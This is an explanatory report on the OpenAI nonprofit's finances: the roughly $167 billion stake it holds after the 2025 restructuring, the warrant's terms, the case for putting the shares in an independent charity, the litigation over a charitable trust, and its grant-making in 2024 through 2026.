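OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists total assets of $14.7 million, nearly all in cash. The newest filing puts the nonprofit's interests in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the total exceeded the assets of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

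The nonprofit did not become that much richer in a year. In its 2024 return, it entered zero on every line for investments. It mentioned its right to profits above the caps only in an explanatory note near the end, where it described its other interest in the company as "small" and gave no value for either. The company had allocated it no income that year, and a right to leftover profits that may never arrive has no ready market price. The October exchange turned that right into the same kind of shares that investors own, which the nonprofit could value based on what investors were paying.

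The nonprofit was entitled to a fair price for what it owned in 2025, and neither its tax forms nor its donations show what that price was. Mittendorf's caution about tax forms applies here, because the nonprofit had recorded the right it gave up at zero, so any number of shares would look like a windfall by comparison. The annual figures in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* add up to about $138 million in contributions from 2016 to 2024, far less than $167 billion, but the fair price didn't depend on how much donors had given.

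The newest total consists of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. OpenAI's October figure of $130 billion covered only the shares, so most of the increase since then comes from counting the rights. Those rights are apparently the warrant the nonprofit received in the restructuring. The warrant pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the further the price is above that level, the more shares the nonprofit gets. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company's value would have to rise from $500 billion to more than $5 trillion.

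The warrant restores some of what the nonprofit lost in the lower rows of the table, where the company does extremely well. It is still a weaker claim than the old one, because the nonprofit would have received every dollar above the caps but under the warrant shares the gains with all the other shareholders. OpenAI has promised "significant additional equity" without giving a percentage.

Nearly all of this wealth depends on one company, OpenAI, which filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Inside Philanthropy noted that OpenAI's value after a listing was unclear. A listing would make it easier for the nonprofit to sell shares and spend the money, but it could also show that private investors had been paying too much. That is a risk because OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion for the two months to the end of November, according to EconoTimes.

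### The case for an independent charity

Even a fair number of shares for the nonprofit would not have satisfied the critics who wanted someone else to hold them. A dissolved charity must transfer its remaining assets to other charitable or public purposes, so the dissolution that Public Citizen had asked Bonta to consider would have removed the money from OpenAI's control. The April 2025 petitioners asked for that transfer directly.

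The case for independence is that a charity with no other ties to OpenAI could sell its shares in the company when it thought the price was too high, or pay for research that embarrassed the company. Both would be harder for the nonprofit's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the attorneys general acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence when they let the restructuring proceed.

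OpenAI argued that the nonprofit's wealth would grow with the company. Its lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit could also draw on the company's technology and staff. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) added that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps it might have waited decades for its first large payment and received nothing if the company fell short.

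Taylor's argument is a good reason to prefer shares to the old profit right, but not a reason for this particular nonprofit to own them, because the shares would gain value just as fast if an independent charity held them. Two better reasons are OpenAI's access to technology and staff and the cost of oversight, since a nonprofit with control but no money would have to ask the company to pay for its own supervision. But because control comes with a separate class of stock, the nonprofit could give most of its ordinary shares to an independent charity, keep enough to pay for oversight and still appoint the company's directors.

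A court could have required OpenAI to protect the charity's financial interests if it had found that OpenAI held its assets in a charitable trust, which would legally bind them to the purpose for which donors gave them. The April petitioners said that such a trust existed, and Musk made a similar claim about his own early donations. OpenAI's lawyers answered that even if a trust existed, nobody had breached it, because the nonprofit still held what it had received for its 2019 assets and used it for charitable purposes. In April 2025 Bonta's office refused Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf, but Musk's own case went to trial in 2026. A search did not show how the court ruled on the trust claim.

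### What the nonprofit has given away

In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and made 22 grants worth $7.6 million. About two-thirds of the money went to alignment research, mostly at universities. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley received $950,000 each for this work. The largest single grant was $1 million for an AI safety fund.

Grants rose to about $41 million in 2025, almost all of it announced in one round in December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described grants to 208 organisations for purposes such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and teaching people about AI. The money reached many more communities than before, but little of this round appears to have gone to safety research, which had dominated the previous year's grants.

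凤凰网 reported that by early December 2026 the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It had committed the full sum promised in March, and had done so ahead of schedule, but much of the money was still unpaid.

The law sets no minimum for this giving. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity. A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. Such a rule might force the nonprofit to sell shares quickly and at a poor price while they were hard to trade. Without it, the directors decide how fast the public benefits from the stake. At $1 billion a year, the nonprofit would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion that Taylor promised in October 2025 for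 health and for protecting society from the risks of AI.
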